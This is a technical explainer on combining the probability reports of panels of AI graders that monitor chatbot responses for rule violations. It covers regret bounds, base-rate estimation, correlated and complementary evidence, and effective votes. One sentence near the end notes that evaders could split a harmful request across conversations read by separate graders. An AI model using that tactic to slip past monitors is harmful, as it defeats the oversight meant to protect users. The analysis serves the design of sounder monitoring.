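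Adding the third grader, C, can slightly improve the operator's forecasts. For example, a rule that returns 0.5 when every grader reports 0.5, and 0 otherwise, has an expected squared loss of 0.0278 with two graders and 0.0253 with three. But the benchmark's loss falls much further, from 0.0100 to 0.0012, because C provides a good deal of evidence and the operator can use very little of it. The rule's extra loss over the benchmark therefore rises from 0.018 to 0.024.

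### Why a thousand graders may be no better than none

For $n$ conditionally i.i.d. graders, Arieli and colleagues prove that every combining rule $f$ has a regret of at least

$$R(f) \ge \frac14 - 3\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}},$$

where the logarithm is natural. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side approaches 1/4, which an operator can guarantee by ignoring the panel and always answering 0.5.

The proof starts from two information structures in which every grader reports either 0.25 or 0.75.

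| Base rate | Graders reporting 0.75 on a harmless response | Graders reporting 0.75 on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 96% |

Suppose the panel is so large that its reports match these shares almost exactly, and that three quarters of the graders report 0.75. The response could be a violation under the 50% base rate or a harmless response under the 70% base rate. If an adversary picks the 50% structure with probability 3/8 and the 70% structure with probability 5/8, each of these cases makes up 3/16 of all items. On these 3/8 of items, the operator's best answer is 0.5, which has a squared loss of 1/4. The benchmark is computed with the structure known and has no loss, so the regret is at least 3/32, or about 0.094. Kong gives this figure as a lower bound for arbitrarily large panels.

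On the other 5/8 of items the operator can still tell the state, because only one explanation fits a share of 25% or of 96%. Arieli and colleagues add a third structure with a base rate of 74%, in which 96% of graders report 0.75 on harmless responses, so a share of 96% becomes ambiguous too. Repeating this step produces a chain of $k$ structures. The operator can then tell the state from the reports only at the two ends of the chain, on harmless responses at one end and on violations at the other.

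With reports of 0.25 and 0.75, the far end never becomes rare. Each new structure needs much more weight than the last to keep the operator at 0.5, and in the chain of three, violations at the far end make up 47% of all items. Arieli and colleagues therefore move the two possible reports close to one half, to $1/2 - 1/(4k)$ and $1/2 + 1/(4k)$. All the structures then have nearly equal weight, and the two ends together cover at most about $1.3/k$ of items. The operator's loss is at least $1/4 - 1/(3k)$, even if the operator knows the whole chain and the adversary's probabilities.

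Each report this close to one half carries little evidence, but the benchmark combines $n$ of them and uses the structure that applies. Within that structure, the expected share of graders giving the higher report differs by at least $1/(6k)$ between violations and harmless responses. Chance moves the observed share by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the benchmark rarely errs if $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. More exactly, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on such chance variation, keeps the benchmark's loss below $e^{-n/(72k^2)}$. Choosing $k = \sqrt{n/(72\log n)}$ makes this bound $1/n$, and subtracting it from the operator's loss gives the theorem.

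The stated bound is positive only from about $n = 1{,}000$ graders, where the formula for $k$ gives 1.4 and there is hardly a chain. At 10,000 graders the bound is 0.16. For a panel of three to nine graders it is negative, so it places no limit on any rule.

### A floor for panels of three to nine

The two-structure argument for pairs of graders extends to small panels. The following calculation is new and does not come from Arieli and colleagues.

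As before, one structure has a base rate of $x$ below 1/2 and graders who report 0 or 0.5. The other is its mirror image, with a base rate of $1-x$ and graders who report 1 or 0.5. Let $r = x/(1-x)$ be the odds of the lower base rate. In the structure with that base rate, each grader reports 0.5 on every violation and on a share $r$ of harmless responses. All $n$ graders therefore report 0.5 with probability

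$$x + (1-x)\,r^n = \frac{r\,(1+r^{n-1})}{1+r}.$$

Violations account for $x = r/(1+r)$ of this, so the benchmark after $n$ reports of 0.5 is $1/(1+r^{n-1})$. In the mirror structure it is one minus that number. If a coin toss decides between the structures, the best answer is again 0.5. Multiplying its squared distance from the benchmark by the probability above gives a floor on the regret of every rule:

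$$\max_{0<r<1}\ \frac{r\,(1-r^{n-1})^2}{4\,(1+r)\,(1+r^{n-1})}.$$

| Graders | Floor on regret | As a root-mean-square error | Base rates that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0225 | 0.15 | 19% and 81% |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.21 | 26% and 74% |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.26 | 33% and 67% |
| 9 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 39% and 61% |
| Limit | 0.125 | 0.35 | Both approach 50% |

Adding a third grader nearly doubles the lower bound on regret. With nine graders, the two possible base rates are 39% and 61%, a range of uncertainty that many operators would find familiar. All nine graders report 0.5 on about 40% of items. The correct combined probability for those items is about 0.975 if the base rate is 39% and about 0.025 if it is 61%.

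The lowest achievable regret may be higher than these floors, because an adversary could use more than two structures. It is certainly higher for very large panels, where the chain argument gives a floor of 1/4, twice the limit in the table.

### Bayes' formula with a known base rate

An operator who knows the base rate escapes all of these constructions. Bayes' formula for two graders extends to any number of them. Multiplying the odds of $n$ reports counts the base rate $n$ times, so the formula has to remove $n-1$ copies. In log-odds,

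$$\log\frac{\hat{x}}{1-\hat{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i} - (n-1)\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For A, B and C the odds are 1 × 1 × 1 × 9², or 81, which corresponds to the probability of 0.988 found by counting. If the graders are Bayesian and conditionally independent, the formula with the correct $\mu$ matches the benchmark on every item, so its regret is zero, whether or not the graders are equally good. If the graders share evidence, the formula counts that evidence several times, even with the correct base rate.

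The factor $n-1$ also multiplies any error in the base rate. If the true base rate is 10% and the operator uses 12%, the base-rate odds are 1.23 times too high. With nine graders, the formula divides by this factor eight times, so the final odds come out about five times too low. For example, if every grader reports exactly 0.1, none of them has found any evidence and the right answer is 0.1, but the formula gives about 0.02.

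| Graders, all reporting 0.1 | Output using 8% | Output using 10% | Output using 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The chain in the large-panel theorem relies on the same effect. Its base rates all lie between $1/2$ and $1/2 + 1/(5k)$, but with enough graders even these small differences reverse the answer. An error in the base rate matters less when the evidence is overwhelming. If nine graders like A all report 0.5, the odds of a violation are 43 million to one with the right base rate and 8 million to one with a base rate of 12%.

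These errors come from a mismatch between the operator's base rate and the one the graders used. Suppose violations occur at a rate of 10%, but three graders all reason from 20%. Each report's odds are then 2.25 times too high. If the operator puts the true 10% into the formula, the combined odds are 2.25³, or about 11, times too high. If the operator puts in the graders' 20% instead, two of the three factors of 2.25 cancel, and the combined odds are only 2.25 times too high. It therefore makes sense to state the estimated base rate in every grader's prompt and use the same figure in the formula, so that a wrong estimate enters the result only once. This works only to the extent that the graders use the number they are given.

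### Estimating the base rate from past items

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of items and count the violations. With $N$ labels, the standard error of the base rate's log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{N\mu(1-\mu)}$. The formula multiplies this error by $n-1$, so the number of labels needed grows with the square of $n-1$. At a base rate of 10%, keeping the typical error in the final odds to a factor of 1.5 takes about 270 labels for three graders and about 4,300 for nine. The sample also has to resemble the items that the panel will grade. If a product launch brings in new users who break the rule twice as often, the old estimate is no longer accurate enough.

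Without labels, the operator can estimate the base rate by averaging a Bayesian grader's past reports. Chen and colleagues note that these reports are enough to determine the base rate when the state is 0 or 1. For the same number of items, this estimate is less noisy than one from counting labels. Grader A's reports have a variance of 0.04 and the labels have a variance of 0.09, so 400 of A's reports give as precise an estimate as 900 labels. But if a grader's reports are two percentage points too high on average, the estimate will be too, however many items the operator adds. Labels don't have this bias, and the operator can also use them to see how the graders' errors are correlated.

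### Asking graders to predict one another

The other remedy needs no past items. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people for both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule, now known as the *surprisingly popular* rule, is to "select the answer that is more popular than people predict".

The structures with base rates of 50% and 70% show how it works. Suppose three quarters of a large panel report 0.75 and so vote "violation". If the base rate is 50%, graders who report 0.75 expect 62.5% of the panel to vote this way, and graders who report 0.25 expect 37.5%, so the average prediction is 56%. The actual share of 75% is higher, so the rule correctly picks "violation". If the base rate is 70%, the average prediction is 88%. The actual share is now lower than predicted, so the rule correctly picks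 "harmless".

The method works for any large panel of conditionally i.i.d. graders that votes "violation" more often on violations than on harmless responses. Each grader's prediction of the "violation" vote share is a weighted average of the expected shares for the two kinds of response, so the panel's average prediction lies between those shares. The actual share is close to the expected share for the response's true kind, so it is above the average prediction if the response is a violation and below it if the response is harmless.

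MIT News reported that, in tests with people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a basic vote weighted by confidence. The questions covered state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks at auction.

Kong uses predictions to recover the base rate itself. Each grader states the average report it expects from the others. If $f$ is the grader's own report, and $o$ and $z$ are the average reports on violations and harmless responses, a conditionally i.i.d. grader expects

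$$p = z + (o-z)f.$$

A grader with no evidence would report the base rate and expect the others to average the base rate too. The line therefore passes through the point where $f$ and $p$ both equal $\mu$. Two graders with different reports provide two points on the line, which is enough to find that crossing:

$$\mu = \frac{p_1f_2 - p_2f_1}{(p_1-f_1)-(p_2-f_2)}.$$

A grader like A expects an average of 0.278 when it reports 0.5 and 0.056 when it reports 0. The line through these two points crosses $p=f$ at exactly 0.1.

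If all the reports are the same, there is only one point, and Kong's rule uses the expectation itself as the base rate. For three reports of 0.5 it returns 0.87, when the right answer is 0.988. Kong proves that for any fixed structure of conditionally i.i.d. graders the extra loss goes to zero as the panel grows, but does not show how large the panel has to be. Small errors in the predictions can also cause large errors in the result. If both of A's expectations were 0.02 too high, the estimated base rate would be 13.6%, and with nine graders the final odds would be too low by a factor of 16.

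Asking each grader what it expects the others to expect, and so on, would give a better estimate of the base rate. For A, after a report of 0.5, the successive answers are 0.278, 0.179 and 0.135, which approach the base rate of 0.1. Kong shows that the answers converge for conditionally independent graders under mild conditions, but considers the questions impractical. The questions also don't help when evidence is useful only in combination. In the earlier example where one grader sees only the question's language and the other sees only the reply's, every answer is 0.5.

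With two graders who give only yes-or-no answers, predictions are worth much less. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, measured regret as the loss in the probability of a correct decision. Without any restriction on the information structure, the lowest guarantee is 0.5 with or without predictions, and always following the same expert achieves it. For conditionally independent experts, the results depend on the kind of rule:

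| Experts | Kind of rule | Best regret without predictions | Best regret with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May differ in quality | Deterministic | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| May differ in quality | Randomized | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equally good | Either | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |
| Equally good, and each signal leads to a different answer | Randomized | 0.1716 | 0.1667 to 0.1673 |

The one large improvement comes from following the expert who better predicted the other's answer when the two disagree. But tossing a coin in those cases guarantees 0.25 without any predictions. For equally good experts, the obstacle is a case in which both always give the same answer, because their predictions are then also the same on every item and add nothing. Asking for predictions as a second question helps much more when the panel reports probabilities.

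The operator could more simply ask a grader for the base rate and put the answer into Bayes' formula, because a Bayesian grader that can predict the others must already know the base rate. However, the operator can check predictions against the other graders' reports straight away, whereas checking a stated base rate takes labelled items. Once the panel has graded many items, the operator no longer needs to ask for predictions and can instead count how often one grader gives a certain answer when another does.

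### A test on language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used such counts to combine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The models chose an option without giving a probability or predicting one another's answers. To deal with the unknown base rate, Ai and colleagues shuffled the options of every question, so that each of $K$ options was correct with probability $1/K$.

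Shuffling suits a question such as which of two responses is better, where the order of the responses is arbitrary. It works less well for asking whether a response breaks a rule, because it treats "yes" and "no" as interchangeable. If grader A votes "yes" whenever it reports 0.5, it is right on 90% of responses, but only half of its "yes" votes are right. After shuffling, all of A's votes count as 90% reliable.

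If the models' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best rule after shuffling is a weighted vote. With two options, each model's weight is the log-odds of its accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time counts 2.6 times as much as one that is right 70% of the time. If the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a majority vote is optimal. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies without labels, from how often the models agreed. On a question with two options, independent models with accuracies $x_i$ and $x_j$ agree with probability $x_ix_j + (1-x_i)(1-x_j)$, so it can be possible to solve for the accuracies from a set of agreement rates.

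Ai and colleagues also tested a version of the surprisingly popular rule and found that it can fail in small, mixed panels. Suppose two models are always right, two others guess at random, and both guessers pick the same wrong answer. A majority vote is tied and must be settled at random. The surprisingly popular rule picks the wrong answer, because each good model's answer predicts the other's and their agreement is therefore unsurprising. They therefore proposed an *inverse* rule, which calculates the expected votes as if each model had given a different answer. In this example it picks the right answer.

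They prove that the correct answer's average lead is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under majority voting, and smallest under the surprisingly popular rule. An answer's lead under a rule is the number of votes it receives minus the number the rule predicts for it. A larger average lead does not guarantee more correct decisions, and the experiments did not always follow this order.

The experiments used eight models, mostly from 2024, and three tasks. UltraFeedback asks which of two chatbot responses is better, and MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options. The third task uses records from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organization, to predict whether a mother will listen to the next health message. The accuracies for a panel of the four stronger models were:

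| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Inverse rule | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Weights from estimated accuracies | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The gains over a majority vote are about 0.5 to 1.5 points. On MMLU the best single model beats every combination, although identifying that model requires labels. Weighting helped more in panels with weaker models. The surprisingly popular rule beat the majority vote in 15 of 16 panels on UltraFeedback, four on ARMMAN and none on MMLU. Its success with people therefore doesn't carry over reliably to language models, and the theorem doesn't explain why it did well on UltraFeedback.

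The accuracy estimates also depend on treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. Two models that make the same mistakes agree as often as two accurate ones, so they would also receive high weights. Ai and colleagues tested panels with two models from each of two families, and the weighted vote still beat the majority vote in all of them. But on the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four stronger models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority vote was right 17% of the time, the inverse rule 19% and the weighted vote 25%.

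## Which kinds of overlapping evidence break the bounds

The guarantees for two graders, and Bayes' formula for larger panels, assume conditional independence. Some violations of this assumption do far more damage than others. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example with medical tests. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the two results as independent will change their mind too much. Two tests that look for different subtypes of the disease may instead complement each other. Someone who knew all the statistical relationships between the tests could combine them correctly, but patients and doctors often lack that data.

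Besides shared evidence and shared errors, AI graders can have *complementary evidence*, where one grader's evidence means little without another's. The derivations and figures below are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Shared evidence leaves the two-grader bounds intact

Suppose that two graders both recognize the topic of a question, and that each also notices some things the other misses. Call the shared part $c$ and the private parts $s_1$ and $s_2$. Assume that the private parts are independent once the state and $c$ are fixed:

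$$P(s_1,s_2\mid\omega,c) = P(s_1\mid\omega,c)\,P(s_2\mid\omega,c).$$

Kong points out that such pairs have the same regret bounds as conditionally independent ones. To see why, consider only the items with one particular value of $c$. Among these items the graders are conditionally independent, with a base rate of $\mu_c = P(\omega=1\mid c)$. Each grader reports $P(\omega=1\mid c,s_i)$, which is what a Bayesian expert would report if these were the only items in the world. The benchmark, $P(\omega=1\mid c,s_1,s_2)$, is also the correct benchmark for these items alone. If $P_c$ stands for the information structure within the group, the extra loss of a rule $f$ over all items is

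$$L(f,P) = \sum_c P(c)\,L(f,P_c).$$

No term $L(f,P_c)$ can exceed the rule's regret over conditionally independent pairs, so neither can their average. The operator does not need to see $c$, or even know that it exists. The lower bound also holds, because ordinary conditional independence is the special case where $c$ is constant. The log-odds rule therefore keeps its regret of 0.0226 however much evidence the two graders share, as long as they weigh it correctly and the rest is independent.

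Blackwell-ordered pairs are the special case in which one grader has no private evidence. If neither has any, the graders are copies. When grader A and a copy of A both report 0.5, the right answer is 0.5, and the average, average-prior and log-odds rules all return it. Bayes' formula with the correct base rate of 10% returns 0.9. Both graders report 0.5 on a fifth of items, so the formula's extra loss is 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032. An operator who knows the base rate and uses it in this formula therefore does worse here than one who doesn't know it.

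### Why a known base rate does not rescue larger panels

The averaging argument holds for any number of graders, but for three or more there was no good guarantee to preserve. What made larger panels useful was Bayes' formula with a known base rate. With shared evidence, the correct formula is

$$\log\frac{\hat{x}}{1-\hat{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i} - (n-1)\log\frac{\mu_c}{1-\mu_c}.$$

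Subtracting the overall base rate instead would remove the extra copies of the base rate but not those of the shared evidence. To remove both, the operator needs $\mu_c$, which differs from item to item.

The mistake can turn evidence against a violation into evidence for one. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 responses answer questions about medicines, and that all 100 violations are among them. Graders who recognize the topic start from a 50% probability of a violation on these responses. Three of them each find a private sign that the same response is harmless, and each reports 0.3. The right combined probability is 0.07. Bayes' formula with the overall base rate of 10% gives 0.86, because each report of 0.3 is above 0.1 and so counts as evidence of a violation.

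Evidence overlaps most when graders are copies of one another. The table shows what happens if the operator applies Bayes' formula, with the correct base rate of 10%, to a panel of A and its copies.

| Graders in the panel | Right answer when all report 0.5 | Bayes' formula | Expected extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.050 |

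An operator who ignored the panel and always answered 0.1 would have an extra loss of 0.040, so with three copies the formula is worse than having no graders. Simple averaging has no extra loss here.

Weaker evidence can lead to larger losses. Suppose nine copies all report 0.2 on half of the items and 0 on the other half, so the base rate is again 10%. The formula gives 0.994 for nine reports of 0.2. The formula's extra loss is about 0.32, more than the 0.25 that an operator can guarantee by always answering 0.5.

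A better rule could avoid these particular losses, but no rule can avoid every loss. The lower bounds for unknown base rates used a coin toss between two information structures. The same construction applies here if the coin toss is part of the world and the graders see the result. For instance, half of all items might come from a category in which 26% of responses break the rule, and half from one in which 74% do. All three graders recognize the category, but the operator does not. Each grader reports 0 or 0.5 in the first category, and 0.5 or 1 in the second. If all three report 0.5, the right answer is 0.89 in the first category and 0.11 in the second, but the operator can only answer 0.5 because they don't know which category the item came from.

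The floors on regret in this example, 0.0225 for two graders, 0.044 for three and 0.090 for nine, apply even if the operator knows that the overall base rate is exactly 50%. They would apply even if the operator knew the whole information structure, because the reports still don't show which category an item came from. The large-panel theorem of Arieli and colleagues can likewise be read as a statement about a single, fully known structure. If all the graders see which structure in the chain applies and the operator does not, the operator's extra loss approaches 1/4 as the panel grows.

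In the two-category example, an operator who knew the full structure would fail only because both categories produce reports of exactly 0.5. If one category produced 0.50 and the other 0.51, the operator could identify the category from the reports. Another example in Neyman's thesis does not rely on such a coincidence. Experts forecast the sum of several independent, normally distributed numbers with the same variance. Each expert sees one private number and one that everybody sees, and reports their sum. With three experts, adding the reports counts the shared number three times, while averaging them gives each private number only a third of its proper weight. The best compromise is half the sum of the reports, which gives each private number a weight of 0.5 and the shared number a weight of 1.5.

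Even this best rule, chosen with full knowledge of the structure, reduces squared error by only 75% as much as someone who saw all the pieces could. For $m$ experts the share is $4m/(m+1)^2$, which is 36% for nine. These percentages are not regrets, and the experts forecast a number instead of a probability, but the obstacle is the same, because a report mixes private and shared evidence that the operator cannot separate.

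Sometimes the operator can see $c$ too. If the shared evidence is the topic of the question, the operator can estimate a base rate for each topic and use that in the formula. A history of similar items may also help. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) studies experts who each see a different subset of a collection of conditionally independent signals. Over repeated forecasts, an operator who starts with no knowledge of the structure can learn the optimal combination in polynomial time in a wide range of cases. The paper also characterizes the cases where this is impossible.

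### A shared error that no grader can see

Graders that share evidence can make the same error because of something they cannot check, even when each is right about what it has seen. Suppose half of all responses break the rule, and a cue in the text points to the right answer on 80% of items. Nobody can tell on which items the cue is misleading. Each grader reads the cue correctly 90% of the time, and their misreadings are unrelated.

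A grader is right if it reads a good cue correctly or misreads a misleading one, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A Bayesian grader therefore reports 0.74 or 0.26. These reports are perfectly calibrated, so an operator who tested each grader separately would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose two graders both report 0.74. Under conditional independence, the combined odds would be (0.74/0.26)², or about 8.1, which is a probability of 0.890. The correct calculation first finds the probability that the cue is positive. Two positive readings make a positive cue 81 times as likely as a negative one, so that probability is 0.988. The probability of a violation is then 0.988 × 0.8 + 0.012 × 0.2, or 0.793.

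| Graders, all reporting 0.74 | Right answer | Bayes' formula assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.958 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.995 |
| 9 | 0.800 | 0.9999 |

Once three graders agree, we know what the cue is. More graders can only confirm this, and they add almost no evidence about whether the cue is right. The formula's extra loss, averaged over all items, grows from 0.008 with two graders to 0.039 with nine.

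Regret understates the harm in this case because the benchmark uses only the graders' evidence, so it cannot detect a misleading cue either. With nine graders, the benchmark's squared loss is 0.16, about four times the formula's extra loss. A combining rule with no regret would still have that loss, and the operator could reduce it only by finding a grader that does not depend on the cue.

The cue also makes estimates of accuracy based on agreement unreliable. Two of these graders agree on 82% of items. If their errors were independent, this would imply an accuracy of 90%, and the method that Ai and colleagues used on unlabelled questions would return that figure. But the graders are 90% accurate only at reading the cue, and their accuracy on the actual question is 74%.

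This kind of shared error does not break the guarantee for a pair of graders. A positive cue means a violation with probability 0.8 and a negative one with probability 0.2, and the graders are independent once the cue is fixed. This is exactly the model Chen and colleagues use for items whose outcome stays uncertain, with hidden probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their version of Bayes' formula uses a report's distances from these two values instead of from 0 and 1. A report of 0.74 is nine times as far from 0.2 as from 0.8, so two such reports give odds of 81 to 1 for a positive cue, as above.

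An operator who knows neither the cue's reliability nor the base rate can use the log-odds rule with $\alpha = 0.585$. For two reports of 0.74, the rule returns 0.773, close to the correct 0.793. Its regret is at most 0.0255 for every structure of this type.

This guarantee depends on the hidden cause having only two values. A hidden cause with enough values can describe any pair of graders, because its value can be the complete pair of signals, which determines each grader's signal. The class then includes every structure, and no useful bound can hold for all of them.

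It also matters that the state affects the graders only through the cue. A factor such as verbosity, the example in *CARE*, can instead influence graders alongside the state, whether or not the response is good. In an extreme case, one grader detects only length, while another judges short responses correctly and always gets long ones wrong. If half of all responses are long, regardless of quality, and half break the rule, neither grader's evidence alone gives any information about violations, but the two combined always show whether a response breaks the rule.

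### Complementary evidence and the bound of 1/4

That extreme case has the same form as the earlier example of a chatbot that must reply in the language of the question. In its simplest version, the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent fair coin tosses, and the state is their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if they differ.

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | State | Graders' reports | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
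| heads | heads | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| tails | heads | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| tails | tails | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

After either result of its own toss, a grader still gives state 1 a probability of 1/2. The operator therefore sees the same two reports on every item, and must give the same answer $f$ every time. Half of the items have state 1, so the expected loss is

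$$\tfrac12(1-f)^2 + \tfrac12 f^2 = \left(f-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac14.$$

This loss is never below 1/4, and the benchmark has no loss, so Arieli and colleagues conclude that every rule has a regret of at least 1/4 if the information structure is unrestricted. Always answering 0.5 guarantees a regret of at most 1/4, so the lowest achievable regret is exactly 1/4.

For independent graders, the lower bound came from the operator not knowing which of two structures was the true one. Here, a single structure is enough to give a lower bound, even if the operator knows which structure it is. Chen and colleagues show that the bound for unrestricted structures stays at 1/4 even if the operator knows how often each grader gives each report.

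To show that the bound also holds against a benchmark that sees only the reports, Arieli and colleagues use two slightly altered structures in which every report is close to 0.5 but never exactly 0.5 (for example, about 0.51 or 0.49). In one structure, the two graders give the same report whenever the state is 1 and different reports whenever it is 0. The other structure reverses this.

Someone who knows which structure applies can tell the state from the reports alone, but an operator who does not know learns almost nothing from whether the reports match. If the two structures are equally likely, the operator's expected loss is about 0.2498 and approaches 1/4 as the reports move closer to 0.5.

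In the version where the reports vary, an operator with labelled items would soon learn whether matching reports indicate a violation or a harmless response. In the pure XOR structure, no amount of labelling helps, because the reports never vary. The operator would have to show one grader both pieces of evidence, or ask the graders for their evidence as well as a probability.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) extends XOR to larger panels with secret sharing, a method from cryptography. In the simplest version, the height of a random straight line at zero encodes the state, and each expert gets one point on the line. One point is consistent with every possible height at zero, while two points fix the line. A parabola takes three points, and more complicated curves take more. Arithmetic modulo a prime number makes this exact. With a threshold of $r$, any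 $r-1$ experts together know nothing about the state, and any $r$ together know it with certainty. If the threshold is three, an operator who tested all the experts singly and in pairs would conclude that they were useless.

Averaging can also hide complementary evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden consider a panel of $k$ experts who are told a threshold drawn at random between 1 and $k$. Every report is uninformative unless the threshold is 1, so no rule can achieve more than $1/k$ of the improvement over the base rate that the pooled evidence would allow. But averaged over thresholds, each additional expert's evidence is worth the same amount, which makes the panel appear not to depend on combinations of evidence.

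They therefore propose a stricter condition, *projective substitutes*. It requires that revealing one more expert's evidence to any two groups of experts never makes one group worse at predicting the other's forecast. XOR violates this condition. At first, the second grader can predict the first one's forecast perfectly, because it is always 0.5. Once both know the result of the second coin, the first grader knows the state and the second can no longer predict its forecast.

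The condition still permits a lot of overlap. It holds whenever the quantity to forecast is a sum of independent pieces and each expert sees some of them, regardless of which pieces they share. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that plain averaging has a useful guarantee under this condition for any number of experts, although the guarantee weakens as experts are added.

### Which kinds to expect in a panel of AI graders

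Graders that read the same text will almost inevitably share some evidence, because any capable model will notice that a question is about medicines or that a response contains an insult. The private evidence is whatever one model picks up and another misses. This situation is close to the shared-evidence model, provided that the graders weigh the obvious features correctly. The two-grader bounds should then be fairly safe, but an operator should not put one overall base rate into Bayes' formula for a panel of nine.

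Common training data can give graders shared evidence or shared errors. Several models might agree because they all learned the same true fact about which medicines are dangerous together, or because they all learned the same outdated advice. High agreement looks the same in both cases. Labels help in either case, because the share of violations among items on which the panel agrees shows how reliable its agreement is.

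If all the graders receive the same prompt, a mistake in its wording affects all of them. Suppose the written criterion leaves out an exception, so it matches the real rule on only 80% of items. Whether an item breaks the rule as written is then the hidden cue. Adding graders makes the panel more certain about whether an item breaks the written criterion, but doesn't correct the mismatch between that criterion and the real rule. Bayesian graders would allow for the chance that the wording is wrong, as the graders who report 0.74 do. Graders that assume the criterion is correct would each report 0.9, and even one such report would be overconfident. Using different models doesn't remove this error, but having a different person write the criterion for each grader might.

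The effect of a written rationale depends on what it contains. Suppose grader B reads A's rationale before reporting, and it conveys everything A noticed. B then has all of A's evidence and its own, so the pair is nested. When both have seen signs of a violation, A reports 0.5 and B reports 0.9, which is already the right combined answer. Bayes' formula with the 10% base rate would count A's evidence twice and return 0.988. The operator knows who read whose rationale, so the best rule is to use B's report. If the rationale leaves out some of A's evidence, the part it includes is shared evidence. If it contains a mistake that B cannot detect, the result is a shared error, even when the two models have nothing in common in their training.

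Pure complementary evidence seems unlikely when each grader gets the whole item, because any one of them could put the pieces together. It becomes more plausible when an operator divides the work. For example, if a policy forbids adult content only for minors, one grader might check whether the user is an adult while another checks whether the response contains adult content. Neither probability settles whether the response breaks the policy, and a combining rule that treats them as two opinions on the same question will fail. People who want to evade monitoring could also create complementary evidence by splitting a harmful request across several conversations that separate graders read. Each part may look harmless, so every grader could correctly report a low probability of harm.

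## Measuring how far AI graders depend on one another

An operator with labelled items can measure how often graders make the same mistakes. The usual summary is the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent graders whose average would be as precise as the panel's. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect items with known answers, similar to those the panel will grade.
2. For each grader, write 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right.
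3. For each pair of graders, compute the correlation between their lists of 0s and 1s. Call the average over all pairs $\rho$.
4. For a panel of $k$ graders, compute

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $k$ errors has $k$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariance terms that average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average, $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. A panel of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent graders would have the same variance. As the panel grows, $k_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.25 no panel can have more than four effective votes.

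The operator should also compute the correlations separately for violations and harmless responses, because conditional independence concerns errors within each group. Suppose two graders each miss 40% of violations and flag 2% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent within each group. If 10% of responses are violations, the graders' errors still have a correlation of 0.24 over all responses, because both graders err more often on violations.

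Long before AI graders, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The upper limit on that smaller number tends to be remarkably low. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a note in the same journal, offered an intuitive explanation of this result. Survey statisticians use the same formula to work out how much less information a sample provides when its members resemble one another.

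### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four datasets test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each of these items has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot responses is better.

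On 1,000 items from MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of graders would provide only 2.6 effective votes. Panels of five averaged 1.96.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single grader | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
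| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

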